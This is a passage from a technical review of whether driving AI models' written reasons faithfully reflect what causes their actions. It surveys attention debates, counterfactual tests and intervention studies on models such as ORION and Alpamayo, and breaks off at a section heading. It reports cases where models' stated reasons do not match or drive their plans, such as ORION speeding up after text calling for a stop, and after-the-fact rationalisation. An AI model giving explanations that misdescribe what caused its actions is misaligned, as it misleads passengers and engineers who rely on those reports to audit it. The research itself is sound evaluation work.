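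Jain and Wallace then changed the attention weights and left everything else fixed. In one negative film review, the network had given a lot of weight to the word "waste". They found another set of weights that emphasised "was" and gave practically the same output. Shuffling the weights of that review at random typically changed the output by only 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1. In some other cases, such as when a network recognised diabetes in a patient's notes, changing the weights did change the output, probably because a few words were decisive.

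Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, removed items at the attention layer by setting their weights to zero and rescaling the others. In one type of network, which attended to the sentences of a document, removing the sentence with the highest weight changed the decision in only about 9 to 14% of documents. This is partly because several sentences can carry the same evidence, as with the red light and the brake lights. But removing items in order of their gradients often changed the decision sooner than removing them in order of attention. They concluded that attention is a noisy predictor of importance.

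Both teams found that attention was more informative when the network mixed less context into each word before weighting it. When Jain and Wallace replaced the LSTM with a simple encoder that handled each word separately, the correlation for film reviews rose from 0.37 to about 0.65. In Serrano and Smith's networks without an encoder, attention weights were roughly as good as gradients. The driving controller is in between, since its convolutions mix nearby pixels but not the whole image. The results for LSTM encoders may therefore understate how informative its attention is, though each of its cells still draws on a large window of the image.

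Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* that Jain and Wallace had detached the weights from the network that computes them. Finding artificial weights that give the same output for one document doesn't show that any trained network would produce them. They also argued that several explanations can be valid at once, so an alternative doesn't make the original false.

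They proposed four tests:

- Fix all the weights at the same value and retrain. For two news datasets this barely reduced accuracy, so those tasks were poor evidence either way, because the networks didn't need attention.
- Train the network again from different random starting points to see how much the weights vary anyway. For one dataset they were fairly stable, while for part of another they varied a lot.
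- Give the weights to a simpler network that handles each word separately. On the diabetes task, it scored 0.75 (out of 1) with the original weights, 0.70 when it learned its own and 0.40 with equal weights.
- Train a whole second network to make the same predictions with different attention. Such networks existed, but their weights were less extreme than Jain and Wallace's artificial ones. They were also usually poor guides for the simpler network, scoring 0.50 on the diabetes task.

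These results are good evidence that attention weights contain information about which words matter, but they don't show that the weights identify what caused a particular decision. Wiegreffe and Pinter say their alternative networks should give pause to anyone looking for one true, faithful explanation, and they separate this from the question of whether attention gives plausible explanations. For a driving explainer described as introspective, the relevant question is whether its explanations are faithful.

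Kim and Canny made a comparison similar to the equal-weights test. They compared their network with an otherwise identical one without attention, which gave every cell the same weight. On one dataset, the average steering error was 4.15 degrees without attention and between 4.15 and 4.19 with it. On another, it was 2.58 degrees without attention and between 2.44 and 2.56 with it. Attention helped substantially only on the smallest dataset. Kim and Canny present this as an advantage, since an interpretable network drives as accurately as an ordinary one. By Wiegreffe and Pinter's reasoning, it is also a cause for caution, because if a network performs as well without attention, its attention weights may not show what caused its actions.

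### Transformers and newer models

By 2020 some researchers thought the dispute was over the wrong question. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) argues that anyone who wants to know which inputs mattered should use methods designed to measure that, such as gradients or deletion. Pandey and Vashisht (2022), in *On the Interpretability of Attention Networks*, studied tasks in which the correct output depends on only one segment of the input. They found that training can produce accurate networks whose attention doesn't reveal the relevant segment. Methods that encourage sparse attention helped, which gives some support to Kim and colleagues' entropy term. But a sparse map can still miss the speed input or mislead readers about which property of a region mattered.

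The survey *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023) judged that the debate was unlikely to end soon. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examined why language models sometimes use a word they have been told not to use. The models' attention to the forbidden word was almost the same when they used it (0.011) as when they avoided it (0.012), and their attention to "Do not" was 0.006 in both cases. The paper describes attention as a routing signal, which shows where information can flow but not whether the model uses it. These figures are averages over many attention maps, so they could hide differences between individual maps, and the task did not involve driving.

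The problem is probably worse for VLAs than for the 2018 controller. A transformer has many attention maps in each of many layers, so there is no single map to align the text with. By the later layers, the features at the position of the traffic light may contain information from the rest of the image and from the prompt. Mixing of this kind made attention less informative in the 2019 experiments, though Serrano and Smith cautioned that their results might not carry over to models with several attention maps per layer. Tests that change a VLA's input or text and observe its trajectory don't depend on attention.

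### Removing one object at a time

*Who Make Drivers Stop?*, by Li, Chan and Chen, looks for causes by removing objects from driving scenes. The network takes about one second of video and predicts "Go" or "Stop". Other software detects and tracks the vehicles and pedestrians. When the network predicts "Stop", the method removes one object from every frame, fills the gap using the surrounding image features, and runs the network again. It repeats this for each object and takes as the cause the one whose removal gives the highest score for "Go".

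A network may behave oddly on edited images, so Li and colleagues also trained theirs on such images. In clips where the driver kept going, they removed an object at random and kept the label "Go", since the driver would presumably have kept going without it. They couldn't do the same for "Stop" clips, because if the car had stopped behind another car at a red light, removing the other car wouldn't make it right to go. This training raised the method's accuracy for parked vehicles from 24.7% to 39.8%. It also produced a different network, so it can't help explain a controller that engineers have already trained and don't want to change.

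*Who Make Drivers Stop?* compares the method with alternatives that the researchers rebuilt. An answer counts as correct if the chosen object overlaps enough with the object annotators marked as the cause. Each score is an average over ten overlap thresholds.

| Method | Crossing vehicle | Crossing pedestrian | Parked vehicle | Congestion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random object | 15.1% | 7.1% | 6.4% | 5.5% |
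| Predicted human gaze | 16.8% | 8.9% | 10.0% | 21.3% |
| Object with most attention | 36.5% | 21.2% | 20.1% | 8.9% |
| Attention, then masking | 41.9% | 21.5% | 34.6% | 62.7% |
| Object removal | 43.0% | 27.0% | 39.8% | 81.0% |

The "attention, then masking" method adapts Kim and Canny's filter to use detected objects instead of blobs. In congestion, choosing the object with the most attention was barely better than choosing at random. Both methods that tested objects by masking them did far better, but the methods used different networks, so the gap isn't due to masking alone. For crossing vehicles, attention did almost as well as removal.

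The annotators marked what they thought influenced the human driver, so the removal test could correctly identify what made the network stop and still be counted as wrong.

The method can also be wrong about the network. In a scene with a group of pedestrians, removing any one of them gave a high score for "Go", although the others were still in the way. Li and colleagues suspected that their way of filling the gap had also weakened the features of the people nearby. The scores fell when they edited the image itself instead, so the scores depended partly on how they removed the person.

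The method also considers only vehicles and pedestrians, and always picks one of them. It would still pick the highest-scoring object for policy C, which mostly continues its own motion, even if removing that object made almost no difference. *DROID* (2021) extends this work with a more elaborate model of how drivers respond. It also learns only from the driver's response, without labels for the objects that caused it.

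### Changing an object without removing it

To find out whether a traffic light's colour mattered, a tester has to change the colour rather than remove the light. Researchers at Valeo, a French car-parts company, developed two methods for making such changes, STEEX and OCTET. Both methods produce counterfactual images, which are edited versions of a scene that change the network's decision.

*Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Autonomous Driving* (2021) reviews both STEEX and OCTET. STEEX changes the appearance of things in the scene but keeps the layout, while OCTET can also move objects. *TACE* (2024), which adapts OCTET to medical images, explains how OCTET works. An encoder converts the image into a set of "blobs" (unrelated to Kim and Canny's attention blobs), each with one code for its position and another for its appearance. A second network can turn the codes back into an image,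 so changing a code changes one part of the scene.

In general terms, such a method searches for new codes $z'$ that are close to the original codes $z$ but change the decision:

$$\min_{z'}\; \ell\big(f(G(z')),\,d'\big)+\lambda\,\lVert z'-z\rVert^2$$

Here $G$ turns codes into an image, $f$ is the driving network, $d'$ is the other decision (such as "go" instead of "stop"), and $\ell$ is large when the network doesn't make that decision. The weight $\lambda$ controls how strongly the search penalises large changes. If the search turns a red light green and the network's decision changes from "stop" to "go", the light's colour is a good candidate for the cause of the stop.

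This is much closer than an attention map to the kind of reason a sentence gives. But the image generator can only make changes it has learned to make, and one edit may alter several things at once, such as the colour of the light and the brightness of the road below it. The search also returns only one small change that works, and there may be others.

### What a text generator could use

A text generator could receive the measured effects of such edits instead of an attention map. Suppose a policy brakes at 2.0 m/s² behind another car at a red light, and a tester reruns the same moment with one change at a time:

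| Change | Braking afterwards | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| The light turns green | 1.9 m/s² | 0.1 |
| The brake lights ahead go off | 0.3 m/s² | 1.7 |
| The car's past motion becomes steady | 1.8 m/s² | 0.2 |

These invented figures describe something close to policy B. A generator that had to mention the change with the largest effect would write "because the car in front is braking", even though a spectator would probably mention the light. If no single change had much effect, the system could try pairs of changes, and if those had little effect too, it could report that it had found no clear cause. Spectators' sentences would still help teach the generator how to phrase a reason, but the test results would determine which reason it gave.

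The main drawback is the amount of computation required. With ten objects in view and ten decisions a second, removing each object once per decision takes 100 extra runs of the network every second, and testing colours or pairs of objects would take more. This is more practical when investigating a recorded incident than during a drive. Engineers could also run the tests in advance on many recordings and train a faster generator to predict the results. Its sentences would then be predictions about what the policy responds to, and engineers could check them by running the same tests on new recordings.

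## From separate explainers to models that write a reason before acting

Kim and colleagues attached their text generator to a finished controller, so its text could not affect the driving. Some later designs trained text and action on shared features, others produced both with one language model, and many recent ones write a reason before planning the trajectory. Text written first can look like the cause of the action even when it is only a readout. It can be a mediator only if the component that computes the trajectory receives it, and even then it may not be one.

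### Two outputs from shared features

Xu and colleagues, who made BDD-OIA, trained one network to predict both the possible actions and the reasons for them. Write $h=f(o)$ for the features that the network extracts from the image $o$. One output layer turns them into actions and another turns them into reasons:

$$a=g(h),\qquad z=u(h)$$

The reasons $z$ don't appear in the formula for $a$, so deleting a reason would not change the action. Reasons do affect the driving through training, which also adjusts $f$ to reduce errors in the reasons. A network trained to predict the reason "pedestrian" needs features that represent pedestrians, and the action layer can use those features too. Xu and colleagues reported that requiring reasons improved the predicted actions.

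BEEF (Behavior Explanation with Fusion), by Ben-Younes and colleagues, explains the output of a network that predicts trajectories. It combines mid-level features, which represent what is in the scene, with high-level features, which are closer to the network's decision. This combination looks like a better basis for a faithful explanation than an attention map. Policy B's mid-level features might encode both the red light and the brake lights ahead, but the features just before its output should mostly reflect the brake lights. But like the 2018 system, BEEF learned from people's explanations of human drives.

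ADAPT, a transformer from 2023, learns to caption driving videos and predict control signals from one shared video representation. Separate parts of the network produce the sentence and the controls, so the sentence is again not used to choose the controls. ADAPT's sentences matched the human ones in BDD-X more closely than the 2018 system's did, but this doesn't show that they faithfully explain how the model chose its controls.

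### One language model for words and controls

A language model produces a sequence of tokens, which are words, parts of words or special symbols. If developers also represent speeds or positions as tokens, one model can produce both the explanation and the action. Each token can depend only on what comes before it, so the explanation can influence the action only if the model writes the explanation first.

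With $o$ for the camera images and the car's motion, $z$ for the text and $a$ for the action, probability theory allows either order:

$$p(z,a\mid o)=p(z\mid o)\,p(a\mid o,z)=p(a\mid o)\,p(z\mid o,a)$$

The middle expression describes a model that writes its reason first, and the last describes one that picks its action first. Suppose that at one junction both models pair "the light is red" with braking 60% of the time, and "the way is clear" with continuing the other 40%. Nobody could tell them apart from their outputs alone. But if a tester replaces "the light is red" with "the way is clear", the first model may drive on, while the second has already chosen to brake.

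Generating the reason after the action has been chosen helps when the reason is meant as a readout of the decision, because the text generator can take the action into account. It also makes rationalisation easy, since the model can cite whatever in the scene would justify that action.

DriveGPT4 is an early example of the single-model design. It answers questions about a driving video and predicts the car's speed and turning angle as text. RAG-Driver also retrieves recorded drives that resemble the current one and gives the language model their explanations and control signals as examples. The spectators' sentences can therefore influence RAG-Driver's text both during training and while it runs. If a retrieved explanation contains "because the light is red", the model can copy the phrase.

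Wayve's LINGO-2, which the company tested on public roads in 2024, produces a commentary along with its trajectory and accepts natural-language instructions. If the car pulls over when a passenger tells it to, that shows language can affect the model's driving, but not that the model's own commentary does, because the model may have learned to use the two kinds of text quite differently.

### Action tokens after the text

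*EMMA* (2024) describes a model built on Google's Gemini that represents all its outputs, including the planned trajectory, as plain text. According to *VLADriveBench* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026), it writes a four-part rationale before the waypoints. The model then generates each coordinate as a continuation of the rationale.

AutoVLA represents a trajectory as a series of action tokens instead of written coordinates. Each token stands for a short physical movement in a codebook that its developers added to Qwen2.5-VL, a general vision-language model. The model writes structured reasoning before it produces the tokens. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* that editing this reasoning directly changes the context from which AutoVLA produces the movements.

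This is about the most direct connection a system can have between its text and its action, because no separate planner can bypass the words. But the context of every action token also includes the images and the car's motion, and the model can rely on those instead of the sentence.

AutoVLA and EMMA can apparently both drive without writing a reason. According to *Alpamayo-R1*, AutoVLA decides case by case whether to reason or act straight away. *NoRD* (Rawal, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) lists EMMA among the models that go from sensor data to a trajectory without a reasoning trace, which is consistent with descriptions of EMMA writing a rationale if the rationale is optional. A model that can drive without writing anything has learned a mapping from images to actions that doesn't pass through words, and it still has that mapping when it does write a reason.

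*AutoDrive-R²* (2025) tries to make the reasoning more reliable with a four-step chain that ends with the model checking its own work. The paper presents interpretability and coherent decision-making as neglected problems, but its reinforcement learning rewards the trajectory for matching the right positions, obeying the car's dynamics and moving smoothly. If the text influences the trajectory, these rewards favour text that improves it, but they don't require the text to describe accurately how the model produced the trajectory.

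### A planning embedding

*ORION* (2025) puts a separate planner after the language model. A vision encoder processes several camera views, and a second module compresses the result and adds information from earlier frames. The language model combines these features with the user's instructions, carries out its reasoning tasks and produces a "planning token". A generative planner then turns this token into candidate trajectories.

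The planning token is an embedding, a list of numbers, and Manalu and colleagues note that the planner works from this embedding rather than from the text ORION prints. The text consists of three rounds of questions and answers about the scene, the important objects and the driving decision. It can influence the trajectory only if it affects the embedding that the language model computes.

Suppose the embedding had just two numbers, one for speed and one for direction. The language model writes "stop for the pedestrian" and sets the speed number to zero. It might have based that number on the sentence or directly on the image of the pedestrian. In both cases, the car stops and the sentence matches the action.

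The embedding also allows the text to affect the action through something other than its meaning. The language model can respond to a sentence's length, its style or one particular word, and the planner can't check whether the embedding agrees with the sentence. Nguyen and colleagues found that ORION behaves somewhat like this, since their changes to its text moved the trajectory in ways that didn't follow from what the text said.

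ORION's developers trained its components together and claim that this aligns vision, reasoning and action. Joint training strongly pushes the language model to put useful driving information into the embedding. It pushes the model much less to put the same information into words, because they come from a different output and have their own training targets.

### A diffusion decoder that receives the text's activations

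NVIDIA's Alpamayo models combine features of both designs. A language model called Cosmos-Reason receives the camera images and the record of the car's motion, and writes a short reason such as "nudge left due to the stopped truck". Then a smaller transformer, called the action expert, computes the trajectory.

The action expert receives the transformer's whole KV-cache for the images, the motion and the reason, rather than the printed sentence or a single summary embedding. The cache holds two lists of numbers, called a key and a value, for each token at each layer. The transformer stores them so that later tokens can use them without repeating the computation.

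From there it works by flow matching, a method related to diffusion. It starts with random accelerations and curvatures for 64 moments, a tenth of a second apart, and refines them in steps:

$$a_{t+\delta}=a_t+\delta\,v(a_t,o,z)$$

Here $t$ runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (the finished plan), and $v$ is the direction of change that the expert computes from the current values and the cache. For example, a single acceleration might start at a random 0.5 m/s² when the right value is −2 m/s² (braking). The ideal direction is −2 − 0.5 = −2.5. With $\delta=0.1$, each step lowers the value by 0.25, so it reaches −2 after ten steps. A simple model of vehicle motion then converts the accelerations and curvatures into positions.

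The text $z$ appears in the formula, so it can affect the planned trajectory, but how much depends on which parts of the cache the expert uses. The images and motion come before the text in the sequence, so their stored activations are the same whatever the model writes. An expert that used only these activations would plan the same trajectory whether the model wrote "stop for the red light" or "the way is clear".

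The expert can also draw on the text's part of the cache without using the words. The activations stored for the word "stop" contain any information the language model took from the images while processing it, perhaps including the distance to the stop line. The expert could use that distance without relying on the word. If a tester replaced "stop" with "continue", the language model might store the same distance in the activations for the new word.

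NVIDIA's researchers also trained Alpamayo's language model to write the trajectory itself, as 128 discrete tokens after the reason. During driving, a separate action expert produces the trajectory instead, because it is faster and its plans are smoother. Training encourages the language model to write reasons that help predict the discrete tokens. The expert learns separately, and the researchers block its errors from adjusting the language model. A close link between the reason and the discrete tokens therefore doesn't guarantee an equally close link to the path the car follows.

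### What the Alpamayo comparisons show

NVIDIA's researchers argue that reasoning should be a functional part of driving. To support this, they compare models fine-tuned on the same clips to produce different outputs. One version learned to produce only trajectories, another first named its meta-actions, such as "stop" or "steer left", and a third wrote a full reason. The table gives the error in metres over about six seconds, counting only the best of six sampled trajectories for each clip. The models have 0.5 or 3 billion parameters, and some of them receive the planned route.

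| What the model produces | Ordinary clips (0.5 billion, route) | Ordinary clips (3 billion, no route) | Challenging clips (0.5 billion, route) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectory only | 0.834 | 0.976 | 0.994 |
| Meta-actions, then trajectory | 0.821 | 0.927 | 0.928 |
| Reason, then trajectory | 0.794 | 0.908 | 0.868 |

Full reasons gave the lowest error in all three settings, with the largest gain on the challenging clips. But meta-actions alone, which state what the car will do without giving a reason, account for about a third of the gain in the first column, nearly three quarters in the second and half in the third. A good part of the benefit therefore seems to come from committing to a decision before planning the details. This pattern didn't hold in a fourth setting, the small model without a route, where meta-actions made the error slightly worse and full reasons still reduced it.

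The remaining gain may not come from the reasons either. The full text describes the decision in more detail than the meta-actions do, and writing it gives the model more computation before it acts. Learning to write reasons may also have improved the model's visual features, as it did for the BDD-OIA network. Comparing separately trained models can't show which of these explains the gain, because the models differ in more than the text they write while driving.

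In simulation, the model that wrote reasons left the road in 11% of 75 difficult scenarios, compared with 17% for the trajectory-only model. Close encounters with other road users fell from 4% to 3%, a difference of about one scenario. The two models drove almost the same distance between at-fault incidents (0.87 km against 0.86 km). The improvement in staying on the road looks real but modest, and the safety benefit around other road users is unproven.

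NVIDIA released the weights of the first model in December 2025. Its successor, Alpamayo 1.5, came out in March 2026, according to NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-1.5-10B* (2026). The two have the same basic architecture, but Manalu and colleagues report that the released version of the first model had only supervised training, while 1.5 also had reinforcement learning. Alpamayo 2 Super followed in August 2026 with 34 billion parameters, about 2 billion of them in the action expert.

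### What NVIDIA claims for the traces

NVIDIA's *LLM Info*, a summary of the Alpamayo family, says the reasoning traces make driving decisions inspectable and auditable. In its introduction to Alpamayo 2 Super, NVIDIA adds that seeing the trace beside the trajectory helps engineers work out whether a failure began in perception, reasoning or action. This assumes that the trace reports the stages the model went through. If the trace omits a pedestrian and the car fails to brake, the engineer would blame perception. But the action expert has its own access to the image activations and might have responded to the pedestrian even though the trace didn't mention one.

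The published evidence is mostly about the quality of each output separately. On NVIDIA's benchmark for driving reasons, which compares a model's text with reference labels, Alpamayo 2 Super scored 0.433 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 0.502. GPT-5.5 has no access to Alpamayo's internal state and doesn't take part in its driving, so a high score isn't evidence of faithfulness.

Alpamayo 2 Super can also write a reason after the trajectory is set. When it labels data, it normally receives the path the car later took and writes a reason for it. If no such path is available, NVIDIA's instructions are to have the model plan a trajectory, then give it that plan as if it were a recording and ask for the reason. This reason comes too late to affect the trajectory. The same network can therefore produce both a reason that may influence a plan and an after-the-fact explanation of that plan, written in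 the same style. Comparing the two would be an easy test. Large differences would mean that at least one of them is wrong about the plan, but agreement could simply mean that both give the most natural reason.

The model that writes the explanation may also not be the one that drives the car. NVIDIA describes the published Alpamayo models as teachers that run in data centres, and expects vehicles to carry smaller "student" models trained to imitate them. NVIDIA also suggests asking Alpamayo questions to find out why a policy behaved as it did. If that policy is a student, or any other network, Alpamayo is explaining another model's behaviour from the outside. Its explanation may be unusually well informed, but it could still be wrong, because the student may have learned to produce the teacher's trajectories by responding to different cues.

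### Text that comes too late to steer

Writing a reason before acting adds delay. Alpamayo's first version took 99 milliseconds per plan on a powerful graphics processor, including 70 to generate a reason of about 40 tokens. The version without text took 29. Several designs avoid this delay by loosening the connection between the text and the action.

OmniDrive can answer questions and reason about a scene, but its planning head doesn't take the reasoning output as an input, so the text can't affect how the car drives. *Reasoning-VLA* (2025) computes the whole trajectory in one step, using learned "action queries" that collect driving information from the features of a vision-language model trained to reason. The trajectory can benefit from that training even if the model writes no explanation. If the model writes one only after the queries have run, the explanation can't have influenced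 the trajectory.

*AutoMoT* (2026) lets reasoning and action run at different speeds. The two parts share attention in every layer, so the action can draw on the reasoning without the reasoning being redone each time. Suppose the model writes a reason once a second and updates its trajectory ten times a second. Most updates would then use a reason about an earlier scene. If a child runs into the road just after the model has written "the road is clear", the car should brake at once, even though the text implies that it should drive on. It would then be better if the action didn't depend on the text, and the text would misdescribe the action until the model wrote a new reason.

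The designs that have text divide up as follows:

| System | What the action part receives | Could editing the text change the action? |
|---|---|---|
| BDD-OIA network, BEEF, ADAPT | Image or video features | No |
| OmniDrive | Features, without the reasoning output | No |
| EMMA, AutoVLA | Images, motion and any preceding text, in one sequence | Yes |
| ORION | One planning embedding | Yes, if the text affects the embedding |
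| Alpamayo | Stored activations of the images, motion and text | Yes |
| AutoMoT | Activations shared with a slower reasoning part | Yes, but the text may be out of date |

A "yes" in the last column means only that the text can influence the action. The designs in the top two rows aren't necessarily worse for a passenger, because an accurate readout would be more informative than an intermediate text that the action part ignores.

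### Driving without a written reason

Rawal and colleagues asked whether a vision-language-action model needs to write reasons. Their model, NoRD ("No Reasoning for Driving"), starts from a 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL. It receives three camera images and the car's speed, acceleration and past path, and produces only action tokens. To make the tokens, the researchers cut recorded trajectories into half-second pieces and grouped them into 2,048 typical movements.

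NoRD was first trained to imitate 80,000 recorded samples from NAVSIM, a benchmark that runs each planned trajectory in a simple simulation and scores it for collisions, staying on the road, progress and comfort. It scored 76.7 out of 100, more than 12 points below the models that write reasons. Reinforcement learning with GRPO, the usual method for such models, raised the score only to 77.2. These early results seemed to show that reasoning was necessary.

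Rawal and colleagues traced the problem to the training method instead. GRPO has the model attempt each scene several times and compares each attempt's reward $r_i$ with the group's average:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\text{std}(r)}$$

A larger $A_i$ makes the model more likely to repeat that attempt. Rewards might differ by only 0.02 on an easy straight road, but by 0.4 on a sharp turn where some attempts crash. Dividing by the standard deviation makes these differences count equally, so training kept refining what NoRD could already do. The score rose to 85.6 with Dr. GRPO, a variant that leaves out the division.

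This is slightly below the models with reasoning, AutoVLA (89.1) and RecogDrive (89.6). When an evaluator picked the best of six attempts after seeing their scores, NoRD reached 92.4 and AutoVLA 92.1, though a car on the road has no such evaluator. On Waymo's benchmark of unusual situations, which compares trajectories with ones that people have rated, NoRD scored 7.71, AutoVLA 7.56, and Poutine, the leading reasoning model, 7.99.

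The 3.5-point gap between NoRD and AutoVLA on NAVSIM can't be attributed to reasoning alone, because AutoVLA trained on considerably more data and receives twelve camera frames to NoRD's three. Gupta and Rawal (2026) list among their model NoRD's failures that it can't see traffic behind the car, since all its cameras face forward or to the side. A fair test would train two copies of one model on the same data with the same inputs, and have only one of them write reasons.

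Gupta and Rawal also argue that generating hundreds of reasoning tokens makes a model too slow for driving, and that reasoning labels cost too much. The speed objection is weaker against Alpamayo, whose reasons are about 40 tokens long, but the cost objection is harder to answer because NVIDIA needed an elaborate procedure to produce the labels.

NoRD drives competitively without writing reasons, so good driving scores alone can't show that a model's written reasons influenced its actions. Rawal and colleagues rightly say that NoRD doesn't show language-based reasoning to be useless, and its success without text doesn't prove that other models ignore the text they write.

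NoRD also gives its passengers no explanation. Its developers could add a text generator that works from NoRD's internal features, but if they trained it on sentences written by spectators, it would have the same weakness as the 2018 system.

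## Testing whether the action depends on the stated reason

When a vision-language-action model writes "stop for the red light" and then plans a stop, a tester can't tell from the match whether the sentence influenced the plan, no matter how many drives they record. To find out, the tester has to edit the sentence, keep the images and motion record the same, and compare the new plan with the old one.

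### Controls for an edited reason

The plan could change after such an edit for reasons unrelated to the new meaning. The software that inserts the text might disturb the model, for example. Nguyen and colleagues check for this with a "selfsplice", which puts the model's own text back through the same software and should leave the plan unchanged. For NVIDIA's Alpamayo models, the stored activations and trajectories were identical. For ORION, the plans differed by less than 2 millimetres at three seconds. The runs being compared also need the same random seed, because Alpamayo's action expert starts from random numbers and would otherwise plan something slightly different each time.

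A model may also react to any change of wording. Manalu and colleagues therefore test a paraphrase, which changes the words but keeps the meaning, and subtract its effect. For an edit $T$ in a scene $s$,

$$\Delta_T(s)=D\big(a_T(s),a_{\text{self}}(s)\big)-D\big(a_{\text{para}}(s),a_{\text{self}}(s)\big)$$

where $a_{\text{self}}$ is the trajectory planned with the model's own text, $a_T$ and $a_{\text{para}}$ are the trajectories planned with the edited and paraphrased texts, and $D$ is the average displacement error (ADE) between two trajectories. If reversing the decision moves the plan by 0.9 metres and paraphrasing it moves the plan by 0.3 metres, the changed meaning accounts for 0.6 metres.

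Manalu and colleagues judge whether a text effect of 0.6 metres is large by blanking the cameras and measuring how far the plan moves. If it moves by 3 metres, the text effect is 20% of the camera effect. This comparison is rough, because a model that never received blank images in training may produce an odd plan. It can also overstate the text's influence, since a weak text effect looks large in a model that makes little use of its cameras.

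However, ADE doesn't capture the direction of a change, so a car that speeds up after reading "stop" can get the same score as one that slows down. Nguyen and colleagues instead measure how much the car's planned forward distance increases or decreases, which shows whether the car did what the text said.

### Training without reasons, images or motion

In *More Than Meets the Eye?*, Song, Huai and colleagues (2025) removed information before training instead of editing text afterwards. They built DriveMind, a dataset of about 50,000 samples from nuPlan, a large collection of real drives. GPT-4.1 wrote the reasoning for each sample and could see the path the driver went on to take. The researchers then trained copies of the same general model, Qwen2.5-VL, each with different parts of the input missing. They use "textual priors" to mean the car's current motion, past path and navigation goal,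 as written in the prompt.

They tested the copies on 14 types of scenario, with 200 scenarios of each type. The open-loop score compares a plan with the recorded drive. For the closed-loop score, the car follows its own plans in a simulation where other road users don't react to it. The table gives results for a three-second horizon.

| What the model had | Open-loop score | Closed-loop score | ADE (m) |
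|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning, images, all priors | 92.6 | 92.4 | 0.33 |
| Images, all priors | 92.6 | 92.6 | 0.33 |
| All priors only | 92.9 | 92.5 | 0.32 |
| Reasoning, images, priors without the past path | 82.8 | 87.9 | 0.78 |
| Reasoning, images, no priors | 54.6 | 79.2 | 2.26 |

Removing the reasoning did not reduce planning performance, and neither did removing the images as well, but removing the priors reduced it greatly. A second general model, LLaVA-1.6, gave much the same results. Reinforcement learning that rewarded accurate plans didn't help the reasoning model, whose closed-loop score slipped to 91.7. Song and colleagues propose that the reasoning is "an ancillary byproduct rather than a causal mediator" of the plan.

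The results are good evidence that a model can do well on this test without reasoning, but weaker evidence that the reasoning model ignored its own text. As Manalu and colleagues point out, Song and colleagues compared separately trained models and never changed the meaning of one model's text in a given scene.

The test also seems too easy to show whether the driving depends on the reasoning. A model without cameras can't see a red light, so if it scores as well as one that can, the test hardly measures the use of red lights, and reasoning about them couldn't raise the score much. Reasoning had the best chance of helping when the model had no priors and had to work from the images. But Song and colleagues didn't train a model with images but no priors or reasoning, so we can't tell how much the reasoning contributed in that case.

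They also measured attention in the reinforcement-learning-trained model as it generated its trajectory. In the final layer, 27% of the attention went to the priors, 19% to the reasoning and 2% to the images. They conclude that reasoning and planning are almost entirely disconnected. This conclusion is too strong, because 19% is a substantial share and the reasoning got more attention than the priors in the shallow and middle layers. Attention is also an unreliable guide to what a network uses.

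Their best evidence comes from interventions on trained models. They added a sideways velocity equal to a tenth of the car's speed to the prompt and left the images unchanged. A car doing 10 m/s would drift 3 metres in three seconds, but the ends of the planned paths moved by 8.7 metres in the reasoning model and 7.6 metres in OmniDrive. In another test, they mirrored the car's past path, so that a car that had merged from the left seemed to have merged from the right, and the planned manoeuvre also reversed. The reasoning model's written reasoning often still supported a left turn, as the scene required, while its trajectory went right.

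In those cases the motion record influenced the plan more than the text did. The text could still have had a smaller influence, which only editing it would reveal. Song and colleagues don't say how many of the plans contradicted the text.

### How far images matter

He, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Visual Information Play a Decisive Role in Vision-Language-Action Model Driving Behavior?*, tested the trained model Impromptu-VLA without its camera images. The model normally receives one front-camera image and a prompt that includes three seconds of the car's past motion. Without the image, its average error on recorded drives rose by only 7.1%, from 0.311 to 0.333 metres. In a simulator that tests collision avoidance, its safety score fell by 14.6%. In one simulator scenario, a stationary car blocked the road. The model slowed down when it had the image, but without it kept driving close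 to the path from the original recording.

The simulator results are hard to interpret because the model crashed in 76.6% of scenarios even with normal images. Reducing the image's resolution by 90% also lowered the safety score by 31.5%, about twice as much as removing the image. A degraded image can apparently mislead a model more than no image does, so blanking the cameras doesn't reliably measure how much a model normally uses them.

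A plan can change a lot while its error changes little, since equal misses to the left and right give the same error. Manalu and colleagues instead measured how far each model's plans moved from its own earlier plans. When they blanked the cameras of AutoVLA, ORION and two Alpamayo models, the plans moved by 2.4 to 3.3 metres on average, so all four models evidently make considerable use of their cameras.

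### ORION speeds up for a pedestrian in the text

Nguyen and colleagues tested ORION in CARLA, the driving simulator that produced its training data. They first checked whether its text agreed with its planned driving. Three language models labelled what each text said the car should do, and fixed rules classified the planned change of speed. Both the text and the plan could be assigned more than one action, since "maintain speed" can mean accelerating if the car is nearly stationary. They counted as agreeing if they had at least one action in common.

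ORION's agreement ranged from 74% to 100% across scenarios and distances, but its descriptions were much worse. When a pedestrian was standing in the lane more than 10 metres away, 60 to 72% of its texts mentioned things that weren't there. In a sample of 126 outputs, 14.3% were self-contradictory.

Nguyen and colleagues then replaced ORION's text in a scene where the city street was empty and the traffic light was green. The table shows how far each replacement shifted the position the car planned to reach after three seconds, averaged over nine random seeds. A minus sign means the car would cover less distance.

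| Text inserted | Change in distance (m) |
|---|---|
| ORION's own text | 0.00 |
| A pedestrian blocks the lane, slow down and stop | +0.19 |
| The traffic light is red, slow down and stop | +0.22 |
| A text ORION once wrote before braking | −0.43 |
| The same text with its words shuffled | −0.42 |
| "depicts" repeated to the same length | −0.82 |
| "depicts" repeated 150 times in each of ORION's three answers | −3.72 |

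Shuffling the words kept almost all of the effect, and repeating the word "depicts", which appears in every scene description ORION wrote on this route, nearly doubled it. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the text affects the plan through arbitrary learned patterns rather than through its meaning.

The shuffled text is slightly weaker evidence for this than it seems. The original text was an instruction to "maintain speed and follow the lane", but ORION braked after writing it. Since the original didn't call for braking, it isn't surprising that shuffling it made no difference.

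The pedestrian and red-light tests are more convincing, because the text called for a stop and the car planned to go farther. The pedestrian text also described a green light, which might have led the car to go. But the red-light text described the light as red wherever it mattered, and its effect was just as large. When ORION drove with these texts inserted throughout, its average speed rose from 6.5 m/s to about 8.2 m/s.

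The high agreement between ORION's text and its plan must therefore come mostly from the images, which influence both. When a real pedestrian is in view, ORION can write "slow down" and also slow down, but the words don't cause the slowing.

### Alpamayo 1.5 slows for an invented obstacle

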